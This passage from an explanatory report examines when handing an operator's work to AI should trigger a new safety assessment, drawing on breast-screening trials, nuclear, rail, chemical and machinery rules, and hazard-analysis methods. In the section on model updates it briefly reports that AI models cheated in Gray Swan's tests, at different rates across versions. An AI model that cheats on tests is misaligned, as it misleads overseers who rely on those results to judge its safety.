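Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, not the 11 fewer interval cancers. With 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. Participants were randomly assigned to groups of almost the same size, so the groups probably started with similar numbers of cancers. Many of the 76 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused any trouble. Finding a cancer early is still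 usually good, because it is easier to treat, but counting interval cancers is a stricter test because it measures what the programme failed to prevent.

### Testing everything at once

A radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look at the image less carefully. Someone assessing the change on paper would have to guess how much less carefully, and how many cancers would be missed as a result. The trial's count of 82 interval cancers already includes any such effect, along with any benefit from the AI's marks and the effect of losing the second reader for most women, and nobody had to think of each effect beforehand. In this sense the trial reassessed the whole changed system, although it involved no list of hazards.

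The trial measured the AI and the radiologists together, so a rise in interval cancers would not have shown whether the AI gave poor scores or the radiologists trusted good ones too much. The result is also specific to one AI product and one make of X-ray machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. A clinic with newly qualified staff can't assume that the 80.5% figure applies to it. The trial was also too short to show whether radiologists lose skill over many years, a possibility that the colonoscopy studies raised.

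The trial also needed a good deal of earlier evidence to be acceptable. Studies on old mammograms had suggested that the AI could sort images by risk. Paper studies and simulations helped here in deciding whether it was reasonable to expose anyone to the new method. The researchers also paused to check the results after about 80,000 women.

### Could airlines run such a trial?

The Swedish researchers needed 175 interval cancers in total to rule out a 20% increase, and they had them because cancer is common. Airline accidents are not. Suppose that one flight in a million has a serious accident (a round figure for illustration). To collect 175 accidents, the trial would need

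175 × 1,000,000 = 175 million flights

which is several years of the world's airline traffic, with half of it flown by a lone pilot during the cruise. No regulator would permit this, and the trial would probably have to stop long before the end if the lone pilots did badly.

Researchers can still use the method for outcomes that happen more often. They could randomly assign crews to fly the same simulator scenario with one or two pilots during cruise, then ask experts who don't know how many pilots were flying to judge each crew's choice of airport. Suppose lone pilots choose badly half the time, roughly as in the A350 experiment, and pairs a quarter of the time (a guess). About 58 crews in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than nine crews, but quite feasible with funding to pay the pilots.

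## When do safety rules require a new assessment?

Safety rules divide changes into those that need a new assessment, often with an outside check, and those that an organisation can make on its own authority. Few organisations could run a trial with 100,000 participants, or pay 58 flight crews, for every change, and the rules don't require it. Most of these rules are older than today's AI, so it isn't obvious how they apply to an AI that takes over part of an operator's work.

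Regulators set thresholds because reassessing every change would take effort away from the changes that matter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this argument in a July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The NRC wants plants and its own staff to concentrate on "issues of genuine safety significance". It adds that if plants need approval to adopt a better method of analysis, some will keep using the worse one.

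Suppose that a plant makes 500 changes a year and has 1,000 hours to assess them (made-up figures). If it treats them all equally, each gets two hours. If it first spends 15 minutes on each and picks out 25 for proper study,

500 × 0.25 = 125 hours of sorting

(1,000 − 125) / 25 = 35 hours for each of the 25

Two hours are not enough to examine a new AI, though 35 hours may be. But if the plant's sorting test fails to identify a dangerous change, that change now gets 15 minutes instead of two hours, so a great deal depends on the test.

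### Replacement in kind

American companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must follow the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. The rule exempts flammable liquids stored in unpressurised tanks if they stay below their boiling point without cooling, so it probably wouldn't apply to a petrol depot. It would apply to the pressurised gas tank whose AI both ran it and responded to its alarms, if the tank held at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas.

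The US rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires the employers it covers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except for "replacements in kind". In August 2026, the US government's online code of regulations (the eCFR) still defined such a replacement as one that "satisfies the design specification". An employer can therefore install a new valve that meets the old valve's specification without further study. Before making other changes, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, and what has to change in the operating procedures.

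An AI that takes over from an operator is not a replacement in kind, because a replacement in kind must meet the design specification of what it replaces, and an operator has none. The plant's operating procedures must make qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdown, so a plant that gives this job to an AI is changing both its technology and its procedures.

The rule does not require the employer to redo the whole hazard analysis at that point, so this is closer to a partial reassessment. A team must update and revalidate the full analysis at least every five years.

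Cutting staff can also count as a change. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on organisational changes, including changes in staffing. If a company installs an AI this year and cuts the night shift next year, cutting the shift may need its own review, even though the equipment stays the same.

### The railway's six criteria

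EU Regulation 402/2013 offers railways three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, and it also determines when they have to use them. Under Article 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a railway first decides whether a change affects safety at all. If it does, the railway decides "by expert judgement" whether the change is significant, using six criteria. For an AI that watches the track on a train with no driver, they might come out like this:

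| Criterion | What the railway considers | AI that watches the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, given other safety barriers | A collision that kills people |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or to the company | New to both on an open line |
| Complexity | How complex the change is | High |
| Monitoring | Whether the company can monitor the change and intervene | Recording is easy, but intervening is hard with nobody in the cab |
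| Reversibility | Whether the company can go back to the old system | Yes, while it still has drivers |
| Additionality | Recent changes that the company judged not significant | Depends on earlier automation |

This change looks significant, but the regulation has no formula for combining the criteria, so two companies could judge a less obvious case differently. When a driver stays in control and the AI only observes, as on the Stuttgart test train, a company can reasonably decide that the change is not significant.

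Reversibility is hard to judge in advance. A railway can put drivers back in the cab during the first year, but ten years later, when nobody is applying the test any more, it may have no drivers and no one to train them.

If the change is significant, the railway has to follow the regulation's full risk management process, and an independent assessor has to examine the work. If the change isn't significant, the railway has to document why. SaRS's *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, stresses that the railway must still identify and control the risks of a non-significant change. The European Commission expects the railway to use its own safety method for this. The significance test therefore mostly decides whether an independent assessor examines the risk assessment. The regulation allows that assessor to work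 for the same company.

The regulation sets numerical design targets for technical systems, and its definition of such a system states that "human operators and their actions are not included". Software that takes over a task from the driver is therefore subject to targets that did not apply to the driver.

In August 2026, the EU's railway agency, ERA, still presented the regulation as applicable. Britain has its own version and is revising it. The industry body RSSB planned to review its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* towards the end of 2026, after the new British version came out.

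### Operator actions at a nuclear plant

Every American nuclear plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment, its procedures and the analyses behind them. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can change what the report describes without the NRC's approval unless the change alters certain conditions of its licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four concern "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident or malfunction happens or how bad it would be. Two cover the new possibility of an accident "of a different type" or a malfunction "with a different result". The last two protect the limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material and the approved methods of analysis.

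Unlike the other rules, this one refers directly to the old assessment's assumptions about people. *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR, current in July 2026) lists "assumed operator actions and response times" among the procedures it covers. If a plant's report assumes that an operator will start a backup pump within ten minutes of an alarm, having an AI start it instead is a change, even if the AI takes two seconds.

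NEI 96-07, the industry's NRC-endorsed guidance on the rule, advises plants to treat replacing a manual action with an automatic one, or the reverse, as adverse. The plant then has to evaluate the change against the eight criteria, even if it seems to be an improvement. The plant may not need approval, but it has to consider what the AI could do that the operator would not. The AI might start a pump that should stay off, or one software fault might disable two pumps that different people used to control. Either could be a malfunction with a different result.

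This is the best of the tests for a straightforward swap, because it applies even if nobody suspects that the AI is worse. But it covers only what the report describes. An AI that advises operators may change how they reach a decision without changing any of the written actions or response times.

To apply the "minimal increase" criteria, a plant must do much of the analysis they are supposed to trigger, because it has to know whether the AI raises the frequency of accidents. Under the July proposal, a plant could use results from its computer model of accident risk to show that an increase is minimal. If its analysts only replace the operator's error probability with the AI's lower one, the calculated risk falls and the change passes. In the gas tank example, this shortcut made the AI look five times better when it was about three times worse.

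The NRC has included some safeguards against this. The model must fully cover the change, the NRC must already have accepted it for another use, and the plant must preserve its safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection). The other six criteria would also remain.

Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for public comments on the proposal. The proposal was presumably still pending in October, because Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, describes a separate October rule as the first major change the NRC had completed under the same presidential order.

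Part 53, a newer American framework for licensing reactors, has a criterion that would suit AI well. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a change fails the test if it causes "more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth". Giving two people's jobs to one AI could fail this test even if the AI made fewer mistakes than either person.

### Modified machines

For factory machines in the EU, the test is whether somebody has made a "substantial modification". The Machinery Regulation of 2023 defines the term and, as adopted, applies from January 2027. The directive that it replaces has no such definition. A change to a machine already on the market or in use is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

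- Somebody makes it "by physical or digital means", so new software can be enough.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine, including the risk assessment. Suppose a factory gives an AI control of a press that a worker used to operate. The worker would have noticed a colleague reaching in, but the AI might not. If the factory has to alter the safety controls to add a light curtain, which stops the press when someone breaks its beam, the modification is substantial. If a fence already keeps everyone out, the factory can keep the manufacturer's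 assessment.

That distinction seems sensible, but a factory that wrongly concludes that its AI needs no new protection also concludes that it has no manufacturer's duties, so it skips the assessment most likely to reveal the mistake. The factory still has an employer's ordinary duty to assess risks to its workers.

### What British regulators say about AI

None of these tests mentions AI, and British regulators have considered whether such general rules are good enough. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study advising the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls the regulator's safety principles "strong" but concludes that the accompanying guidance needs interpretation and further reasoning before anyone can apply it meaningfully to machine learning. One part of the study applies the principles on human factors directly to machines, as if they were people. Like Nolte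 and colleagues' work, the study mostly covers AI that finishes learning before it goes into use.

The rail regulator, ORR, is also adapting its existing rules. In May 2026 it published an AI Action Plan, which its *Reform of regulators and regulation* describes as a way to provide clearer guidance and reduce unnecessary barriers. Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026 UK Railways* reports that ORR will update its guidance on the railway risk assessment method without creating separate rules for AI, much as the FCA has done in finance.

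In healthcare there is more support for new rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, as HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) explains. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so this doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

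The Commission's final report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, appeared on 10 September 2026. Its foreword includes a challenge from the public to let AI do what it is good at and people do what they are good at. This is close to how Fitts and colleagues divided work between humans and machines in 1951.

One recommendation is staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to a learner driver's plates. The Royal College of Radiologists, which supported the Commission's work, lists continuous monitoring in real use as another (RCR, 2026), and MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) adds stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. These recommendations are not yet rules, and the MHRA says the government will respond separately.

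Under staged authorisation, a hospital would ask how much it may do with the evidence it has so far, rather than whether it needs a new assessment. This suits AI, whose behaviour in practice is hard to predict on paper. But if the developer replaces the model between stages, the evidence from the earlier stage may no longer apply.

### A handover in small steps

Companies often introduce AI gradually. At first it might only show an operator a forecast. A year later it recommends valve settings, then it applies them once the operator agrees, and later unless the operator objects. Finally, the company gives the operator three more tanks to watch. No single step looks like replacing a person, but by the end the operator is hardly involved.

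The railway test is the only one of the four designed to catch this. Under the additionality criterion, a company has to consider a change together with "all recent safety-related changes" that it judged not significant. The regulation does not define "recent". Its predecessor, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), counted changes since the last full risk assessment process or since the regulation took effect, whichever was later. That starting point is better, because otherwise a company could hand over a task slowly enough to avoid a new assessment.

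The nuclear rule can let small steps add up. After each change, the updated safety report becomes the baseline for the next. In a paper from 1999, the NRC (1999) records that its commissioners wanted "minimal" to mean more than negligible, so each step can use up some real margin. For the consequences of an accident, the agency's staff proposed that an increase could be minimal if it took up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the guideline limit. Suppose that each step of a handover delays the closing of a valve slightly and so raises the calculated radiation dose. If seven steps in a row each use the full 10%, the share of the original gap that remains is

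0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

More than half of the margin is now gone, although no single step has exceeded the 10% limit. A second limit, on the total, may stop this sooner. An advisory committee to the NRC objected that the 10% figure was not sufficiently justified, and wanted a better explanation of how to manage incremental changes. Plants must send the NRC a summary of their changes at least every two years, so an attentive inspector could notice the pattern.

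Under the chemical rule, each step goes through management of change separately, but the hazard analysis must also be revalidated every five years, which can catch what the separate reviews miss. The revalidation team must check that the analysis matches the current process, and at least one member must know that process from experience. The team would probably notice that the operator no longer operates the tank, though possibly almost five years late. The definition of substantial modification doesn't provide for adding up earlier changes to a machine.

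### A new version of the model

When a developer updates an AI, its behaviour may change even if its name and job stay the same. In Gray Swan's tests, one version of Claude Opus cheated much less often than the version before it, but an update to another model could make that model cheat more.

Under the chemical rule, whether an AI update needs a new assessment depends on how the plant specified the first version. If the specification only requires the AI to keep the pressure below a certain level, nearly any update will satisfy it, and the plant can treat the new version as a replacement in kind. The new switch at Buncefield had a similar problem, since it did the same job as the old one but needed a padlock to work. The exemption for replacements in kind is much safer if the AI's specification also states how often it may fail on a fixed set of tests, what it must do when a sensor stops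 working, and which other safety measures it must not share a fault with.

A railway might well judge an update not significant. The update comes from the same supplier and serves the same purpose, and the railway can go back to the old version if it has kept a copy. The possible consequences of a failure are still serious, but no more so than with the version already in use. Additionality helps here too, because a dozen minor updates count together.

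The nuclear rule would apply to an update that affects how the plant performs or controls a function in its safety report. Engineers would then have to show that the new version can't fail with a different result, which is difficult when they can't follow how the model reaches its output. For machines, a planned update from the manufacturer is not a substantial modification. Instead, before selling the machine, the manufacturer has to consider foreseeable hazards from its intended evolution. This works only if the manufacturer can predict what later versions will do.

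An AI that learns continuously is a harder case still, because all four tests start from a decision to make a change, and here there is no such decision and no new version. The Commission's continuous monitoring would instead respond to changes in performance, whatever their cause. It works better when the AI handles more cases. If a depot fills one tank a week and its AI's error rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the first error would still take about two years to appear, on average. A breast-screening programme with 1,000 mammograms a week would notice within weeks if the AI began to flag twice as many women, though cancers that it missed would take much longer to come to light. Monitoring is therefore a good trigger for a new assessment in hospitals, but a poor one for rare but catastrophic failures, where somebody has to test each version before it goes into use.

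### AI that nobody proposed

Staff may also start using AI without asking anyone. An operator might paste a list of alarms into a chatbot and ask what is wrong, or have it rewrite a long procedure as a short checklist. The equipment and the official procedure stay the same, and no manager has approved a change or knows there is one to assess.

None of the four tests would reliably lead to a new assessment when an operator asks a chatbot for advice. The railway regulation places its duties on a "proposer", and in this case there isn't one. The nuclear rule covers changes to the plant and its written procedures, and asking a chatbot for advice changes neither. A chatbot on an operator's phone doesn't modify the machine beside it.

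The chemical rule comes closest, because employers must keep their operating procedures in line with "current operating practice" and certify every year that the procedures are accurate. An employer may learn about the chatbot by asking operators how they do the work, but not by signing the certificate at a desk. A visit to the control room might also reveal such habits, like the supervisors' use of an alarm clock at Buncefield.

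The ai@cam programme at Cambridge (2026) points out that the practices that develop on hospital wards will influence how AI becomes part of care, whatever regulation requires. Members of the public consulted by the Commission wanted to know when AI is in use, but a hospital can't tell patients this unless its staff report it. Staff are more likely to report a useful shortcut if doing so leads to a quick assessment rather than a reprimand.

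## How is a reassessment done, and what can be kept from the old one?

An organisation that decides to reassess, because a rule requires it or because someone has mentioned the chatbot, rarely has to begin with a blank page. The old assessment holds years of work on the hazards, and much of it is still true. The hard part is telling which parts those are. One workable order is:

1. Describe what the AI will do and in what conditions, then list everything the person did, including duties that no procedure mentions.
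2. Mark each existing safety measure as keep, adapt, drop or replace.
3. Look for hazards that are not in the old assessment.
4. Work out what job is left for people and how well they are likely to do it.
5. Decide what result would be good enough, and test the new arrangement against it.
6. Write down what will trigger a repeat.

A full reassessment follows the same order, except that the organisation draws up its own list of hazards before it consults the old one.

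### Listing what the person did

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, recommends looking at the whole system before the AI itself. Developers often can't specify exactly how an AI should behave or explain how it decides, which makes hazard analysis of the AI alone very difficult. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) recommends that developers begin by defining the conditions in which the AI is designed to work. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess them all, but it is feasible to assess an AI that only checks typed prescriptions for adults on four hospital wards.

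The procedures list the person's written duties. Finding the unwritten ones takes interviews, old logs and time spent watching people work, and it is still easy to miss a duty that people perform without thinking of it as one. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation* (Suzuki, 2025) gives an example from the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka. The railway plans to automate driving there from about 2028 but keep a driver in the cab.

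At present, drivers brake by hand when they stop at a station. If they keep needing a stronger brake setting than usual, they suspect that the brakes are wearing out and tell the maintenance staff. The automatic system would brake harder and go on stopping in the right place, without any alert, until the brakes were too weak and the train overran the platform. Bainbridge warned about this kind of fault, which automation hides by compensating for it. Suzuki recommends software that compares the expected brake setting with the actual one and alerts maintenance if they keep differing.

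A driver asked to list their duties might well say "stop at the platform" and leave out "monitor the brakes". So it may be more useful to ask who would notice if equipment slowly got worse, and how.

### Keep, adapt, drop or replace

Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, went through the existing safety measures for European trains that run without a driver. They studied software that drives the train, reacts to incidents and exchanges data with the trackside. (It need not use AI.) The measures they list fit the four labels well:

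| Decision | With a driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Automatic train protection brakes if the train goes too fast | Works the same way |
| Adapt | A passenger alarm sounds in the cab, and the train brakes if the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds | Someone else has to receive the alarm, and the braking rule has to change |
| Drop | A device checks that the driver is alert | Has no purpose while nobody is driving |
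| Replace | Staff guide passengers out of a burning train | The train stops at a safe place, opens its doors and announces the evacuation |

The rule that a train brakes if nobody responds to a passenger alarm within ten seconds is sensible with a driver on board but can become dangerous without one. A driver who sees that the train is in a tunnel can override the brakes and carry on to a safer place. On a train without a driver, the alarm might go to a control centre, but if the train is out of contact, nobody there can respond, and it could stop in the tunnel with a fire on board.

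Even dropping a safety measure needs some thought. For example, the device that checks a train driver's alertness has to come back on if the driver takes over again. Foreste and colleagues propose that another system on the train should monitor whether it does.

Foreste and colleagues also had to choose among the three ways of accepting a risk under EU Regulation 402/2013. Codes of practice covered only a few hazards, such as speeding, partly because most are written for trains with drivers. No existing system was similar enough to serve as a reference, although metros provided some ideas. They therefore used explicit risk estimation for most hazards. They began with strict limits, as low as one failure in a billion hours where many people could die, and relaxed them where an independent safety measure would prevent the accident or make it less severe.

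The limit for the software that controls traction and braking ended up at one failure in 10 million hours, while the limit for the function that imitates the driver's actions stayed at one in a billion. The designers had assumed that the driving software would need only the lowest level of safety, but the analysis couldn't confirm this. The sorting therefore also affects cost, because the more old measures still work, the less strict the new software's safety requirements are and the cheaper it is to develop.

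The analysis by Foreste and colleagues has important gaps. They assumed that the old safety measures were fully independent of the new software, and they left out cameras and other sensors. They also started from failures of individual functions, so hazards that belong to no single function need a separate analysis that starts from how the railway operates.

They also report that analysts on an earlier project had already found some of the same problems, but did little more than hand the designers a list. Several of the problems were still there in the next version of the design.

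### Looking for new hazards

Sorting old safety measures won't reveal a hazard that nobody needed a measure for. One method of finding such hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback, including where no part has failed. Nancy Leveson, who ran the missile-defence experiment with John Knight, wrote the *STPA Handbook* (2018) with John Thomas. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

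1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, find the situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. Here they are for the fuel depot's AI and its command to close the valve on a tank:

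| Kind of unsafe command | At the depot |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AI leaves the valve open when the tank is nearly full |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The AI shuts the valve against a full flow and sends a pressure surge down the pipe |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The AI closes the valve before it has opened the one to the next tank |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The AI stops turning the valve before it is fully shut, and petrol keeps trickling in |

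The bow-tie diagram left out the pressure surge, but an analyst using STPA finds it as soon as they ask when closing the valve would be a bad idea. The AI in that row may be doing exactly what its developers trained it to do, without any fault.

Suzuki applied the method to the planned Shinkansen system and described eleven scenarios in detail, many with no broken part. In one, the control centre learns of an obstacle on the track and has no time to set a signal, so it tells the driver by radio to slow to 70 km/h. Meanwhile, it sets a signal for a different speed limit further along because of heavy rain. The driver sees the new limit on the cab display, thinks it is the radio order now sent as a signal, and concludes that he no longer needs to slow down by hand. The train reaches the obstacle too fast, even though both instructions were correct and all the equipment worked.

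In another scenario, a sensor detects a child standing between the train and the platform doors, where the attendant can't see them. The attendant has nearly always been able to see whatever set off the sensor, and has formed a habit of paying little attention to it when nothing is visible, so the attendant lets the train go.

Suzuki argues that older methods, which look for failed components, would often miss such cases. That is plausible, but Suzuki used only STPA, on a design pieced together from public plans, so the thesis doesn't show what a good team would have found with another method.

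For AI, the analyst also needs to know what might cause an unsafe command. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts for finding these causes in each part of the control loop, including the AI's decision-making, its picture of the situation, its sensors and any delays. The prompts are for a simple system in its operating phase and don't yet fully cover several AI agents working together.

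### Adapting the older methods

Many safety engineers have never used STPA. Chambers, of HSE's Science Division, proposes adapting the methods they already know, so that engineers can work with AI specialists without learning a new approach. The proposal does not represent HSE policy. The example is again the self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a system part by part and uses guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to imagine how each part could deviate from the plan. Chambers adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Applying "misinterpretation" to the vehicle's sensors raises the possibility that the vehicle could mistake a shiny floor for open space and drive into something.

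Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) lists the ways each component could fail and scores them for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a priority. In Chambers's sample, a vision system that misreads its surroundings gets

9 × 5 × 7 = 315

and a deliberate attack on the sensors gets

10 × 2 × 8 = 160

The attack has the highest severity of the four failures in the sample but the lowest priority, so an assessor should also look at severity separately.

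Poor training data appears in two places in the adapted fault tree, which shows that one cause can produce several failures. The last method is layer of protection analysis.

Khlaaf rejects two of these methods for AI. Engineers developed fault trees and FMEA, a simpler version of FMECA, for hardware that breaks at random and at a known rate. Software fails because of its design rather than wear, and it fails the same way whenever the same situation arises. Khlaaf thinks methods that assume random failures won't reveal such design problems.

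This is a strong objection to the likelihood scores. Nothing like a pump's repair history supports the 5 for misreading the surroundings, even though it looks like a measurement. The objection has less force against the guide words, which only help assessors imagine what could go wrong. An error rate can also be meaningful for software if the assessor specifies the setting. The same shiny floor may fool the vehicle every time, but how often the vehicle meets one depends on the factory. The rate therefore applies only to that AI in that factory, and nobody should reuse it for another site.

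### Four methods in the mining industry

*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* describes four methods that Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried in 2021 in three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine industry participants. The workshops covered driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely controlled coal plant.

Besides STPA and FMECA, the groups used hazard identification (HAZID), a guided discussion of what could go wrong, and Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER). In SAfER, the team considers the different ways in which people might decide what to do, such as following the procedure, copying a colleague, guessing or putting the task off. Participants rated each method from 1 to 5:

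| Method | Easy to learn | Effective overall |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

Participants already knew a method similar to HAZID. They rated HAZID most useful for identifying threats, but pointed out that it relies on people who remember past events, which is a problem for a new system. They had trouble applying FMECA to people rather than equipment. STPA was the hardest to learn, but many liked its control diagram, and one said that drawing it was a good way to get the team to agree. SAfER scored highest for effectiveness, although some participants didn't regard it as a risk assessment. Participants didn't complete a full analysis with it in any of the workshops.

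These scores can't show which method is best. The effectiveness ratings are all within 0.26 of each other, and the surveys from after the haul truck workshop are missing, which leaves responses from at most 17 people. Each group spent about 75 minutes on each method, always in the same order, so they had already discussed the same system three times when they reached STPA. The ratings also measure participants' opinions of the methods. Hassall and colleagues note that the methods produced similar information.

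Their conclusion that no single method is enough seems reasonable. They suggest starting with a diagram of how people and machines interact, as in STPA. A team would then use HAZID for an existing system, or a mixture of STPA and FMECA for a new one, and finish with a version of SAfER to study people's decisions. They have not yet tested this sequence of methods.

### What is left for the pharmacist

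Finding the hazards doesn't tell an organisation how often they will cause harm. Suppose that a hospital pharmacist checks 10,000 prescriptions, of which 200 contain errors, and catches 90% of the errors (all the figures in this example are made up):

200 × 0.1 = 20 errors missed

The hospital installs an AI that flags 95% of the errors, and from now on the pharmacist sees only the prescriptions it flags. An assessor might enter the AI and the pharmacist as two independent safety measures and multiply:

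200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 error missed

This would be right if the pharmacist still checked every prescription and the two made their mistakes independently. But the AI now decides what the pharmacist sees, so the hospital catches an error only if both of them do their part:

not flagged by the AI: 200 × 0.05 = 10

flagged, but missed by the pharmacist: 190 × 0.1 = 19

The total is 29, nine more than before the hospital bought the AI. Both components are as good as the assessor thought, but the assessor wrongly treated a filter as an extra check.

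That calculation keeps the pharmacist's old rate of 90%, which may no longer be right either. If the pharmacist catches 98% of the flagged errors,

10 + 190 × 0.02 ≈ 14 errors missed

and the new arrangement is better than the old one. To break even at 20, the pharmacist can miss only ten of the 190 flagged errors, so they have to catch

180 / 190 ≈ 94.7%

There are good reasons to expect an improvement. Suppose the AI flags 500 prescriptions, of which 310 are fine. Errors then make up 38% of what the pharmacist sees, compared with 2% before, which makes it easier to stay alert. The pharmacist also has up to 20 times as long to check each prescription.

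There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The AI may flag two drugs that interact when the real problem is the dose, and the pharmacist may deal with the interaction and move on. If the AI flags 3,000 prescriptions instead of 500, only about 6% of them contain an error, and the pharmacist may start to click through the warnings. The hospital may also use the time saved to give the pharmacist other work. The old figure of 90% doesn't account for any of this, and an assessor can't work out the new figure by reasoning alone. The hospital has to measure it with the new AI, the new workload and its own staff.

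### What survives

The pharmacy's old assessment is still useful, but some entries are much safer to keep than others:

| Old entry | At the pharmacy | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Wrong drug, wrong dose, ignored allergy | Keep, and add new ones |
| Severity | A tenfold overdose can kill | Keep, unless it relied on someone stepping in |
| Incident history | Errors from past years | Keep, and use them as test cases |
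| Error rates | The pharmacist catches 90% | Measure again |
| Independence | The pharmacist checks the doctor's work without help | Work out again |
| Vigilance | Someone looks at every prescription | No longer true |

Roughly speaking, facts about drugs and patients survive, while facts about how people work together do not.

The incident history needs some care. It consists of mistakes that people made and other people noticed. Suppose the hospital tests the AI on the 180 errors that the pharmacist caught in the past, and it flags 95% of them, or 171. The other 20 errors were never in the records, and they may well be the harder ones. If the AI flags only half of those, its true rate is

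(171 + 10) / 200 = 90.5%

and it leaves 19 errors unflagged instead of ten. The pharmacist would then have to catch all but one of the flagged errors just to match the old result.

### A test that the new arrangement could fail

The hospital should decide what results it will accept before it sees any, as the Swedish breast-screening researchers did. It might require that no more than 20 errors in 10,000 prescriptions get through, and that no more life-threatening errors get through than before. Without the second requirement, the AI could meet the first by catching many trivial errors, even if it missed a few deadly ones.

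If the AI really does flag 95% of errors, the question is whether the pharmacist catches at least 94.7% of those. A run of 56 flagged errors without a miss would give 95% confidence:

0.947⁵⁶ ≈ 0.05

But this is a harsh test. A pharmacist who catches 98% would get through it only about a third of the time:

0.98⁵⁶ ≈ 0.32

A fairer test uses 200 flagged errors and allows up to five misses. A pharmacist who catches 98% of them would pass about four times in five, while one at the break-even rate would pass less than one time in twenty.

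To run the test safely, the hospital could have one pharmacist work with the AI while a second checks every prescription before it goes out. Collecting 200 flagged errors would take about 10,500 prescriptions, which the second pharmacist would need about 88 hours to check at 30 seconds each. The AI saves about 79 hours per 10,000 prescriptions, because nobody reads 9,500 of them, so a busy hospital would soon recover the 88 hours, after about another 11,000 prescriptions.

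The test would also measure how often the AI itself misses errors, since the second pharmacist sees the prescriptions it did not flag. But the second pharmacist will miss some errors too, and the first may behave differently with a colleague checking afterwards. Planting some known errors, and removing them before they reach a patient, would help with the first problem.

### When to do it again

The result applies only to the version of the AI that was assessed and the way it was used. The hospital should reassess if the developer changes the model, if someone adjusts how readily it flags prescriptions, or if a new ward starts using it for children. It should also reassess if a serious error gets through or if staffing or workload changes a lot. Even if none of this happens, the hospital should set a date to reassess, late enough that the pharmacist has had time to form new habits.

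Improvements count as changes too. Suzuki points out that analysts have to update the STPA once a railway adopts one of its recommendations, because a new alarm or button may create hazards of its own.

Chambers warns that reassessing at fixed dates or after particular events can miss risks that change gradually. The doctors' prescribing, for example, may shift little by little, without any single event to prompt a reassessment. The hospital could plant 50 known errors a month and count how many the AI fails to flag. The AI would miss two or three at its original detection rate of 95%, but about ten if the rate had slipped to 80%, and somebody would notice the difference. Detecting the decline from real errors would take much longer, because most of them are in prescriptions that nobody reads any more.

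### Who can do this work?

A reassessment needs people who know the job, people who understand the AI and someone who can run the analysis. Participants in the mining study said every method required a facilitator. The European train analysis drew on contributors from twelve organisations and covered only part of the system. A small pharmacy has no such team. It could reasonably take the list of hazards and the basic tests of the AI from the developer or a larger hospital, but it would still have to measure its own pharmacist's performance.

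Changes cost less when the analysis starts early, which is why Suzuki carried it out while the Shinkansen system was still a concept. If a hospital finds out before buying the AI that the pharmacist needs to see more prescriptions, it can write this into the contract.

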